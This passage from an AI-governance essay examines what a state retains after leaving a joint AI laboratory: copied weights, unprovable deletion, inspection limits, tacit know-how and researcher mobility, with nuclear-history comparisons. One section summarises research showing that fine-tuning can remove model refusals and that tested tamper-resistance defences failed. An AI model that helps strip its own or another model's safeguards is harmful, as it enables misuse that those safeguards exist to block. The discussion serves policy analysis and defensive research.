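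Researchers in the departing state could also study the model's internal workings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors can use models with public weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where the provider's monitoring makes flaws harder to find directly. If the laboratory's newer models descended from the copied one, the departing state could likewise practise attacks on its copy and then try them on the systems the remaining members were using.

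Finally, the copy can produce training data, such as worked solutions to problems, for a successor model. A member with hosted access could collect answers too, but the operators could limit how many.

A state that leaves does not get the next version of the model. Moonshot later gave Kimi K3 more post-training and released the result as Kimi K3.1 Pro. *JFinBench* (2026) reports that the new version, which is the same size, scored 3.5 points higher on questions from Japanese financial qualifications. A state with only the Kimi K3 weights would have missed that improvement. It could try to improve the model itself from the same starting point, but it would not have Moonshot's training examples and methods.

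A state that leaves also stops receiving fixes. If the laboratory found a dangerous fault a year later, it could correct the models it hosts but not the copy abroad. The remaining members might then want to warn the state that left, for the same reasons they might share safety methods with it.

The weights also do not contain the training data in usable form or instructions for building a new model from scratch. A state with only the weights would therefore have a very good model that slowly went out of date. If it also kept the laboratory's methods and trained staff, it could use the model to help build a replacement.

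### Why a state cannot prove deletion

A treaty could require a departing state to return or delete its copy of the model weights, but the state may keep another copy even if it publicly hands over a disk. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) explains that returning a locked safe unopened shows that the holder has given up its contents, whereas someone who returns a digital file may have kept a duplicate that is just as good as the original.

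Proving that one still has a file is much easier than proving that one doesn't. *Proof of retention*, a post about preserving old AI models, describes a method in which a developer registers a digital fingerprint of the weights and later publishes short proofs that it still holds the matching file. There is no equivalent for showing that a state lacks a file, because a state that has kept a copy can withhold the proof. Keeping a hidden copy is also cheap. The post estimates that storing a model of several terabytes costs a few hundred dollars a year.

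Computer scientists can use a proof of secure erasure to check that a particular device has erased its memory. The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, then asks for the data back or checks samples of it. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that had kept its old files would not have room for all of it. The definition in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) requires the inspector's data to be as large as all the device's writable memory and to match the memory's contents at some point.

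The machine with eight data drives can store about 31 terabytes on them. To keep Kimi K3 there, its owner would have to discard about 5 per cent of the random data. Each randomly chosen sample would then have a 5 per cent chance of falling in the missing part, and checking 100 samples would detect the cheating more than 99 per cent of the time.

The device could still falsely pass the check by getting the missing data from another machine, so many protocols require the inspector to disconnect it from everything else. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three protocols that tolerate outside help as long as the connection to the helper is fairly slow. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares several protocols, including one formally proven to erase the whole memory and another that needs less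 computation but erases only a small fraction.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* includes this kind of wiping in a plan for checking rival states' data centres. In the version on the forum LessWrong, Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of AI servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives hours. The inspector would have to know how much memory each machine had and rule out help from others.

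Even a perfect result would cover only the machines the inspector tested. It would provide no information about a drive in another building.

Quantum physics makes it possible to prove deletion, but only for information in quantum form. In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, the sender encrypts a message using the states of many single particles, which the recipient cannot copy. To delete the message, the recipient measures the particles in a way that destroys the information needed to read it. The measurements also produce ordinary data, which the sender checks against a private record. If enough of it matches, the recipient almost certainly can no longer read the message, even if someone later reveals the key.

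This scheme would not help with weights that a member has been using. Its guarantee holds only if the recipient did not have the key while it held the encrypted message. To run a model, a member needs readable weights in the ordinary memory of its chips, and it can copy those freely. The scheme is also impractical for such large files. *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (2026) notes that every message needs a new secret key at least as long as the message, which for Kimi K3 would be more than 1.5 terabytes.

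### What inspectors could establish

Suppose a state leaves on good terms and deletes its copy of the weights. It wants the other states to believe this, perhaps so that they will keep selling it hosted access, so it declares all its data centres and lets inspectors in.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could count a data centre's chips, install cameras to make sure none were removed, and check records of how the chips had been used. If the inspectors also wiped the machines, they could be fairly confident that the declared computers no longer held or ran the model.

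Inspectors would have much more trouble ruling out a copy elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ways to look for hidden computing, such as suppliers' records, infrared satellite images, and checks for secret rooms in data centres. These methods work because a large computing cluster needs specialised equipment and gives off heat, so they would not find weights stored on a drive in a drawer. Belfield's audits would cover only the largest data centres, and a reader of Cankaya's paper objected that the plan fails if a government can build sites unknown to inspectors. Cankaya agreed that this was very important but treated it as a mainly political problem outside the paper's scope.

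A state that was cheating could therefore pass the same inspection as an honest one. If the remaining members thought beforehand that there was a 30 per cent chance of a hidden copy, a clean result at the declared sites should leave their estimate at 30 per cent. To revise it, they would need a check that a cheater might fail. If a check caught half of all cheaters and never accused an honest state, a clean result would lower the estimate to about 18 per cent.

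People are probably the best source of such evidence, because someone has to make a hidden copy and look after it. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for many kinds of claim. But a single trusted official could hide a disk, so these methods seem more likely to expose a programme that uses the copy than one that only stores it.

Monitoring would help more if it began on the day the member received the weights. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose devices that record a fingerprint of everything passing through a data centre's cables, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). Inspectors could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have a secure facility check it. If guards also stopped anyone from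 taking a drive out of the building, a departing state could offer decent evidence that the model had never left. But the state would have had to accept this monitoring while it was still a member in good standing, and it would have lost much of the independence that comes with having its own copy.

Inspections could also limit how a state that has left the agreement uses a hidden copy. One machine would be easy to conceal, but a service for millions of people would need large data centres and many staff, which are harder to hide. The state might keep the model for intelligence work or research but be unable to use it openly across its economy.

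Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly argue that agreements to transfer knowledge or finished models depend mainly on whether the receiving state can show that it will not use them against the sender. They expect better technology to make this only marginally easier in the next few years. The remaining members would do best to decide on a transfer as if the copy were permanent, even if the treaty requires deleting it.

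### Safeguards inside the model

If the remaining members cannot get the weights back, they might try to make the copy less dangerous. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests. Scher and Thiergart suggest models that also refuse to help break international agreements, which they think is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research. A laboratory could perhaps train its models to refuse certain kinds of work for a former member.

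The holder of the weights can try to train away the model's refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that helps explain why this works: fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without removing them. A little more fine-tuning can then bring back the hidden abilities.

In the broadest recent test, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 models with public weights, including five with special defences. For each combination, they searched for the settings that most weakened the safeguards while lowering the model's score on a general test by no more than 10 per cent. They then rated its answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher ratings for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. Tampering could push every model's rating above 0.74.

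The defences helped little. One lowered a model's worst score by 0.12, but even before tampering the defended model scored only about 18 per cent on the general test, against 45 per cent for the ordinary version. Some defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack, in one case cutting the harmfulness score after tampering from 0.56 to 0.07. None withstood the full-strength attack, and a state would have no reason to use a weaker one. Even harmless fine-tuning weakened the safeguards, so a member could damage them by accident while adapting the model to its own needs.

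Most of these models had at most 8 billion weights, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Hossain and colleagues also tested models with 32 and 70 billion and found them about as easy to tamper with. Little public evidence exists for the largest models because their developers rarely report such tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only frontier model with public weights whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. As of November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still describes resistance to tampering as a central unsolved problem.

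O'Brien and colleagues instead favour removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Fine-tuning cannot revive knowledge the model never had, and *TamperBench* did not test this approach. A government with its own experts and data could still try to teach the model what was missing, so filtering would probably be more useful against criminals who obtained the weights than against the state that leaked them.

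None of these safeguards would stop a departing state from using the model for ordinary work. A copy that reliably refused to help with weapons would still write software, analyse documents and assist with AI research, and the state would have it for free. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to restrict where the model can run, for example by encrypting the weights so that only particular chips can use them. The member would hold a file it could not read, and how much it benefited from the model would depend on who controlled the chips and the keys.

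## Practical know-how that is not written down

Even a member without a readable copy of the weights would probably have engineers who helped train the model. They would take their skills home, but skills may not transfer as reliably as a file, because they can depend on colleagues who stayed behind and they fade without use.

### Tacit knowledge and secrets

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) describes "things that we know but cannot tell". Cyclists keep their balance without being able to explain how, and may even be mistaken about how they do it. Lessons help, but pupils still have to discover through practice what the teacher could not put into words. Polanyi finds the same in intellectual work. A medical textbook lists the symptoms of a disease, but students learn to recognise it only by practising on patients.

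The sociologist Harry Collins uses a broader definition. For Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, tacit knowledge is anything scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not set out, or cannot set out, in formulas, diagrams or instructions. Some of it is simply secret: an expert withholds a trick of the trade, or a journal has no room for it. Collins calls this concealed knowledge and separates it from four kinds that remain even when the expert is willing to tell everything:

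- The expert and the learner pay attention to different details, so neither mentions the one that matters.
- The learner has to see or feel something that words and pictures do not convey.
- The expert does something important without realising it.
- Nobody can fully explain the ability, as with speaking one's native language.

A state that takes a secret recipe with it when it leaves an agreement can store the recipe for years and then give it to any competent engineer, which it cannot do with the other four kinds of know-how. Those kinds are also harder for the remaining members to protect, because a duty of secrecy can cover a recipe but hardly a researcher's habits.

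### Copying a laser

Collins first studied physicists who were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had built it in 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. For *The TEA Set* (1974), he interviewed physicists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at the North American laboratories they had learned from.

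Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and some had unpublished reports to work from. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or taken on somebody from it. Four of the twelve links Collins traced involved a person moving for a long period.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins describes a detail that defeated people who tried to build the laser from articles. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, but a circuit diagram does not show the required wire length. People naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory knew to build a frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode.

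The experts did not always know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. A British group could not achieve that precision. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both groups' lasers worked.

Secrecy explains part of the pattern. Some researchers told Collins that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Contact was also not the only possible route, since a British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. The study therefore shows that articles were a poor substitute for contact, but it doesn't rule out that a strong team could have managed without it.

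A few weeks of contact can be enough to pass on a technique, as the later sapphire case shows. A Moscow team had reported for about 20 years that sapphire crystals could vibrate for far longer than anyone in the West had managed to measure. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow, but the Glasgow group still could not reproduce the result. They succeeded after another week together in 1999. One of the Glasgow physicists then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, which shows that a single trained person can be enough to carry a narrow technique to a new laboratory.

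### Whether a state can lose a technology

A skill that exists only in people can die out with them. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on judgement that people learn from experienced designers. If those designers retired without training successors, the physics would remain in textbooks, but a government that wanted the weapons back would have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them.

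The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises evidence that designing nuclear weapons takes practical know-how that is not written down. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of an American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American project. In interviews in the 1990s, American designers insisted that computer programs had not removed the need for human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers left.

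The copying times are only a rough measure of missing skill, because they also reflect money and industry. The Soviet Union, for example, had to mount an enormous production effort in a country devastated by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might produce a crude device fairly quickly. Their argument is therefore about delay and quality, which both depend on how much else the country has lost. Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that lasting disarmament means taking apart a whole system of materials, skills and institutions. A state that left an AI agreement would usually be trying to keep such a system going.

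Britain is the closest of these cases to a state leaving a joint laboratory. Its scientists came home with direct experience, but it still took Britain years to build a bomb. According to *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007), most states that built nuclear weapons had sent some of their scientists abroad to train and brought them back. A small group can apparently start a national programme if the government gives it time to teach others.

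### What a departing team would keep

Training a frontier model takes many skills at once, and some of the skill lies in how groups work together. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, drew a contrast with ordinary software in an August 2025 interview with Heath, *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*. In ordinary software, one person can work on saving files while another works on the screen layout. In a frontier model, one group's choices in early training affect, often unpredictably, what others can do in post-training or when they try to make the model run faster. Collins took a similar view of laboratory craft in a 2010 book, reviewed by Taber (2013), arguing that much tacit knowledge belongs to a community and that individuals draw on it.

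Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project needs eight specialities and the departing state has a 70 per cent chance of getting an expert back in each. If these chances are independent, it has a complete team only about 6 per cent of the time. If it had sent two people in each speciality, each with the same chance of returning, the figure would be 47 per cent. A large member is therefore likely to keep much more working know-how than a small one, even if both take home the same documents. A team with a gap could still continue the project, but it would have to learn the missing skill by trial and error.

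The team also has to keep practising. *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, in Foreign Policy In Focus, quotes an analyst named Ford, who warns that a former nuclear power could find its former skills "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence". AI engineers can practise on small models almost anywhere, but they can learn how a very large training run goes wrong only by running one. If the remaining members cut off the state's computing time and it has no large cluster of its own, its engineers will gradually lose that skill.

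The agreement's remaining members can also lose know-how when a state leaves. If that state's nationals made up most of one group at the laboratory, the remaining members might struggle to do the group's work even with every document it wrote.

### How tacit frontier AI work is

In the same interview, Luan said that fewer than 150 people in the world could be trusted with a very large computing budget to train a frontier model. Luan thought that another 500 or so would be extremely valuable alongside them, and that the total was probably under 1,000. The estimate is one insider's impression. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites it in the notes to its draft treaty, which would ban some AI research and check compliance partly through interviews. Inspectors could keep track of a few hundred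 experts much more easily than tens of thousands.

Experts can be scarce even when their knowledge is not tacit. Few people have had the chance to direct a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and developers keep much of what they learn secret. Luan considers the very high pay of leading researchers rational because so few have the experience. But a company that hires a rival's researcher may be paying for secrets as well as skill, so high salaries are not clear evidence of tacit knowledge.

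Luan also said that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier, and that newcomers from physics or finance could contribute very quickly if they had a few colleagues who had already learned the lessons of earlier training runs. This fits Collins's findings, in that the skill spreads through contact but does not take a lifetime to acquire. A member whose staff spent four years at a joint laboratory could bring home people near the frontier.

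AI work should also be easier to record than laser building. Researchers write their instructions as code, and the computers can log every setting and result. A departing team with the code would not have to guess at details like the length of a wire. The records would help less in explaining why someone stopped a run that looked healthy, or which odd measurements were worth investigating. DeepSeek's rapid progress after o1 suggests that a good team can work out a great deal without contact with the original developers, though DeepSeek's researchers already had years of practice together.

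Frontier AI work seems to rely less on unwritten know-how than laboratory craft does, but much of it is still not written down. Missing know-how would probably delay a departing state by months if it had an experienced team and enough chips, but might delay it by years if it had only documents and a handful of returning staff.

### When the model has the know-how

Copied weights could shorten that delay. Carrigan quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can store and copy in documents or computer files, and tacit knowledge, which they cannot effectively transfer by impersonal means alone. Model weights have features of both. Engineers cannot read them as instructions, and the developers never wrote down the rules the model follows, but anyone who copies the file gets the model's abilities.

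In 2001 Collins used language as an example of an ability that people can pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models now write fluently after training on text, even though no one has stated all the rules of language. A model trained on enough code, error reports and research discussions could pick up some of an engineer's judgement in the same way. The departing state could then ask it why a training run had failed, or have it carry out experiments.

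Two studies from February 2026 measured how much language models help beginners with practical scientific work, though the work was in biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covered tasks done on a computer. Beginners with ordinary internet access got about 5 per cent right, and those who could also use language models got over 17 per cent. On one coding task, the models raised the average score from 0.17 to 0.78 out of 1. On a test of long written answers, they made no clear difference.

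The results were weaker in physical laboratory work. In the randomised trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), beginners carried out laboratory tasks with or without access to models. Those with access needed less time and fewer attempts to grow cells, but the benefit did not extend across the tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The researchers suggest that people learn sterile technique, or how to judge the health of cells by eye, better from a demonstration than from text. They also warn that a model's high score on written tests can exaggerate its practical value.

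AI research resembles the computer tasks more closely, since a model can read the code, run it and see the result. But even with help, the beginners got most answers wrong, and a test question is much simpler than a project in which dozens of choices interact. A departing state's staff would be more experienced than these beginners, so they would ask better questions and notice more of the model's mistakes, but they might need its help less. Neither study measured AI research, and both are a poor guide to the most capable models of late 2026.

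The leading companies' use of AI has moved faster than these studies. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some large technology companies already said AI wrote a substantial share of their code. By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Experienced people still direct the work there, so the laboratories' success does not show what a depleted team could do with the same model.

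In the earlier example, if a model could stand in for a missing expert two times out of three, the team's chance of covering all eight specialities would rise from about 6 to 43 per cent. The documents the team brought home would also be more useful, because the model could help fill in what they leave out.

Much of this help would be available to any state with enough chips, since developers have publicly released strong models such as Kimi K3. A copy of the joint laboratory's model would add the most if it was much better at research than the public ones, or if it had been trained on the laboratory's own code, failed experiments and internal discussions. Training on that material would make the model a better assistant for the laboratory's staff. But every member with a copy of the weights would then also hold some of the staff's know-how, including that of groups where it had no people.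 The laboratory could avoid this by keeping its internal records out of the shared model and using them to train a separate one that it never hands over.

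## People trained at joint laboratories

When governments have ended scientific partnerships, the people in them have usually continued their work elsewhere. The best-known cases come from the early years of nuclear technology. Money and industry also affected how fast the nuclear programmes advanced, but the cases show how much a partner could stop by ending cooperation.

### Britain and France after 1945

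Britain and the United States combined their atomic bomb research under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. A British mission of around two dozen scientists worked in many parts of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. In August 1946 President Truman signed the McMahon Act, which stopped American officials from sharing atomic secrets with any other country, including Britain. The law cut off new information, but the mission's members still had the knowledge they had gained at Los Alamos.

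A British cabinet committee decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb. William Penney, a mathematician who had studied the effects of blast at Los Alamos, led the design work, and Britain tested a bomb on 3 October 1952. Britain lacked knowledge in areas where its people had not worked. The British mission had been at Los Alamos but not at the American reactors that made plutonium, so British engineers had to design their own reactors.

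Britain's independent programme later helped to restore the partnership. In 1958, after Britain had also tested hydrogen bombs, the United States changed its law and resumed cooperation. The Soviet launch of Sputnik had made the United States more willing to work with its allies, but Britain's programme also gave it something to offer in return. A state that left an AI laboratory with a strong team might also be able to negotiate its return.

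The spy Klaus Fuchs had been a member of the British mission, and his arrest in 1950 derailed talks on renewing cooperation with Britain. A joint laboratory is at risk of being spied on even if no state ever leaves the agreement.

France gained from a joint programme in which it was not a partner. Several French scientists who had escaped the German invasion spent part of the war at the Montreal Laboratory, which Canada and Britain set up and later became part of the American-led bomb project. One of them, Lew Kowarski, supervised construction of Canada's first reactor, which started up in September 1945.

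The French government founded its atomic energy commission, the CEA, the following month. Kowarski returned from Canada to manage the building of Zoé, France's first reactor, which began running on 15 December 1948. The chemists Bertrand Goldschmidt and Jules Guéron also moved from Montreal to the CEA, and Goldschmidt's group extracted the first French plutonium from Zoé's fuel.

France tested a bomb in February 1960, but in 1945 it had not yet decided to build one. The people who returned from Montreal brought general skills in reactors and chemistry, and later governments chose how to use those skills. It is hard to say how much time this saved, because French physicists had been among the world leaders in the field before the war. A departing state's AI engineers would have similarly general skills, so even if the remaining members knew the state's intentions when it left, they could not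 predict how it would later use those skills.

### China and the Soviet experts

China kept the people Soviet experts had trained after the experts went home. The Soviet Union agreed in October 1957 to help China develop nuclear weapons, then refused in June 1959 to hand over a promised sample bomb. In July 1960 it announced that it was recalling all its experts from China, about 1,400 people across many industries, and they left within weeks.

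China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, just over four years later. Its programme included the Chinese engineers who had worked beside the Soviet experts, and it could also draw on people trained in the Soviet Union. The physicist Wang Ganchang had been a deputy director of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, which the Soviet Union, China and other communist states ran together. He returned to China in 1960 and soon joined the weapons programme.

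China kept more than training. The Soviet Union had already delivered much of the equipment for a uranium enrichment plant, and some of China's leading scientists had studied in America or Western Europe. The recall of Soviet experts still caused serious disruption, particularly where they took with them plans that nobody else understood.

This resembles what would happen if the most advanced member left a joint AI laboratory. The other members would lose their teachers and perhaps their computers, but would keep whatever their own people had learned. They would be safer if their staff had done the central work rather than just watched.

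### Gernot Zippe and the waiting period

The Soviet Union was more careful with the foreigners who had worked on its bomb project. Before letting them go, Soviet officials moved them to non-secret work for a time so that their knowledge would become outdated. One of these foreigners was Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer captured by Soviet forces. He belonged to a team of about 60 Germans and Austrians who developed a new kind of gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium.

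Zippe left in 1956 and soon discovered that Western researchers were still behind the Soviet team. Between 1958 and 1960 he rebuilt the centrifuge from memory at the University of Virginia. European engineers developed the design further, and it became the basis of Urenco, the enrichment company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up by treaty in 1970.

The waiting period failed because knowledge becomes outdated only when other people make progress. Soviet officials had apparently assumed that the West would find the same solution or a better one while Zippe waited. A joint AI laboratory might make the same mistake with a method that only it had found, though AI research moves much faster than centrifuge research did in the 1950s.

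Zippe's knowledge was also unusually portable, because a skilled engineer could remember how one machine worked and rebuild it in a small workshop. Nobody could remember and rebuild a whole frontier training programme this way, but someone might well remember one good idea for training models more cheaply.

### Whether civilian nuclear help leads to weapons

Britain, France and China are a biased sample because all three succeeded, and historians have less reason to write about trained people who went home and built nothing. Political scientists have tried to correct for this by comparing many countries.

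In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He compared countries year by year, allowing for other influences such as military disputes. Countries that had received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they faced a security threat. The pattern held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists.

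The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, also runs a technical cooperation programme that provides training, equipment and advice. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps that produce and process reactor fuel) were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

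These associations may exaggerate the effect of the help. A government that already wants a bomb has a strong reason to ask for civilian training first, and researchers cannot measure private intentions well enough to rule this out. Critics of Fuhrmann disputed the causal claim in the same journal a year later. One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had found in *Importing the Bomb* (2009) that countries were more likely to acquire weapons if they had received "sensitive" help, such as help with enrichment plants, a much narrower category than civilian cooperation.

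In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a country more able to build a bomb, but argues that it also has political effects that make the country less likely to do so. Other governments watch the country more closely, so they are more likely to notice a secret weapons programme. The country also has more to lose from sanctions, because its power stations depend on foreign suppliers.

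Even a large relative effect can leave the absolute risk small, because few states have ever tried to build a bomb. If a country has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, and training triples that chance, the chance over 20 years rises from about 2 per cent to about 6 per cent. That increase could matter a great deal for a weapon that can destroy a city, but most countries that received training would still never start a programme.

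The dispute is mostly about motives, so its lessons for AI are limited. Hardly anyone doubts that training makes a country more capable, but most countries do not want nuclear weapons. Nearly every government wants better AI, so a state that left a joint laboratory would probably put its trained people to work at once. Miller's argument may apply better to AI. Other members would learn from a state's dealings with the laboratory who its experts were and what they could do, and a state that relied on the others for chips would have much to lose by leaving.

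### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Some of the most detailed evidence on where AI researchers go after training abroad concerns DeepSeek. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, for the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. They found career histories for 201. Of these, 111 had been only at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one, most of them for a year.

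In 2025, 15 of the 201 were at American institutions, so 34 of the 49 with American experience had gone elsewhere, mostly to China. Of the nine who had spent at least five years in the United States, only three were still there.

The Hoover Institution extended the study in June 2026 to seven papers and 356 authors. The proportion who had spent their whole careers in China was almost unchanged, at 145 of the 271 with known histories. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent had ended up in China. How long researchers stayed in America did not predict whether they went back, but only 13 had stayed five years or more, too few for a firm conclusion.

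The study started with people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, so it largely missed those who had stayed in America and joined American companies. Its figures therefore do not show that most Chinese researchers who train in America go home. If 1,000 researchers trained abroad and 900 stayed, a study of people employed at home would find mainly the 100 who had returned. Estimating how many of a laboratory's staff would go home would require following everyone who trained there.

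The catalogue also seems to have mixed up some people with the same name. Zegart and Johnston's list of current employers includes a children's hospital in Boston and the drug company Otsuka, which are unlikely employers for DeepSeek's authors. They also describe Wenfeng Liang as having moved back and forth between China and the United States, but DeepSeek's founder, who has that name, built his career in China. Mistakes like these would tend to exaggerate how much foreign experience the company's researchers had.

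The finding that more than half had never worked or studied outside China is probably more reliable, because mixing up names would usually add foreign employers to a person's record. A country with that many home-trained researchers would depend little on staff returning from a joint laboratory, but in a small country they might be most of the people who had ever worked on a frontier model.

The update also found 31 people who had worked on all seven papers, from early 2024 to April 2026. DeepSeek has evidently kept a core team together for more than two years. For a departing state, keeping such a team together could matter as much as the number of people who return.

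### Staff who do not go home

A state that leaves could also lose people. Some of its best researchers would be living in the host state when it withdrew, with good jobs, colleagues they liked and children in local schools. The remaining members could offer to let them stay.

Suppose a member has 100 engineers with frontier experience, 60 at home and 40 at the joint laboratory. If the state leaves the agreement and 25 of those at the laboratory stay there, it keeps 75. That loss counts against leaving, so trained people are partly a recallable benefit. But the remaining members can only make the engineers an attractive offer, and each engineer decides whether to accept.

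The loss would be worst if the 25 included everyone with a particular skill. The people with the rarest skills would also get the best offers, so the state would probably lose a larger share of its ability than of its trained people.

People have defected from joint laboratories before. The German physicist Heinz Barwich worked on the Soviet bomb project for ten years after the war, then returned to direct East Germany's main nuclear research centre and held a senior post at the joint institute in Dubna. When he defected to the West in 1964, East Germany lost an expert whom the Soviet programme had trained.

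A government that planned to leave could reduce its losses by choosing staff with close family at home, keeping each posting short, or bringing people back on routine rotations before giving notice. It could also make sure a team at home had the most important skills. The other members might take these preparations as a sign that it planned to leave, although a government could make them just to build up its own industry.

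If a joint laboratory openly promised to hire anyone whose government withdrew, small countries might send it second-rate people, because they already worry about losing their best scientists to richer countries. The laboratory's research would then suffer, and the small countries would learn less from it.

Goldstein and Salib want their American-Chinese laboratory to recruit the best researchers from both countries by offering the highest pay and the most resources. They see the spread of ideas between the two groups as an advantage because they want neither country to get ahead. If one country later left, both would start with much the same knowledge, which might be less dangerous than a race in which one side had a secret lead. But if most of the researchers settled in one country, that country would have an advantage.

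The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind Scher and colleagues' proposed ban on some AI research, worries about experts leaving member states because it thinks even a few could greatly help a project in a country outside the agreement. Its draft treaty would forbid citizens of member states from helping with banned research anywhere, a legal duty that would still apply after they changed jobs. The group also suggests paid positions in safer research for former AI developers, partly because this would make them more expensive for an outside state to hire.

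Such payments have a precedent in the International Science and Technology Center, which several governments set up in the 1990s to give former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX*, part of the same draft treaty, mentions the centre in its notes. The article itself would also let inspectors monitor where researchers with experience in banned fields live and work. Governments that thought the research could end in catastrophe might accept this, but in an ordinary joint laboratory it would probably drive away people who had other offers.

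### China's travel limits

Some governments use travel controls to keep their experts at home. China had long restricted travel by some people in sensitive state jobs. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that the companies were asking top engineers and researchers to hand over their passports. Both articles rely on unnamed sources.

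By September the controls covered some relatives. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives needed permission even for short trips. The rule was not a complete travel ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to every restricted person's family. Family controls matter because someone whose children are at home is less likely to stay abroad.

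A separate set of border rules took effect on 15 September. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that the rules let the authorities stop a citizen from leaving if they have broken technology export or import rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. A citizen who commits crimes abroad that endanger national security can be kept in China for six months to three years from the day they return. China's internet regulator said the rules were aimed at illegal activity and would not affect ordinary travellers.

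China reportedly stopped the chief executive of the AI company Manus from leaving the country in March, before the new rules existed, while Meta was trying to buy the firm. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that studies export controls, cites these reports in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026) and concludes that the rules give such exit bans a clear legal basis.

Critics object to how much the rules leave to officials. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the authorities could define security offences vaguely and adjust them easily, so outsiders would learn only from actual cases how far the rules reach. The campaign group Human Rights in China, or HRIC (2026), points out that a ban for conduct abroad requires no court, charge or defence. It adds that officials decide only after people have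 returned, so they may not know they are trapped until they have crossed the border.

A government that left a joint laboratory could therefore use exit controls to keep staff who had already come home, but the controls might deter others from returning. A researcher still at the laboratory, who had shared technical work with foreigners every day for years, might fear being unable to leave again. Bloomberg expects China's exit limits to push ambitious specialists to choose early in their careers between staying in the country and leaving, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

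The controls would also make it harder to run a joint laboratory. If a member had to approve every trip, it could decide which of its researchers the others met and could quietly withdraw its people by refusing permission. The other members could reasonably ask it to approve postings in advance and for their full length.

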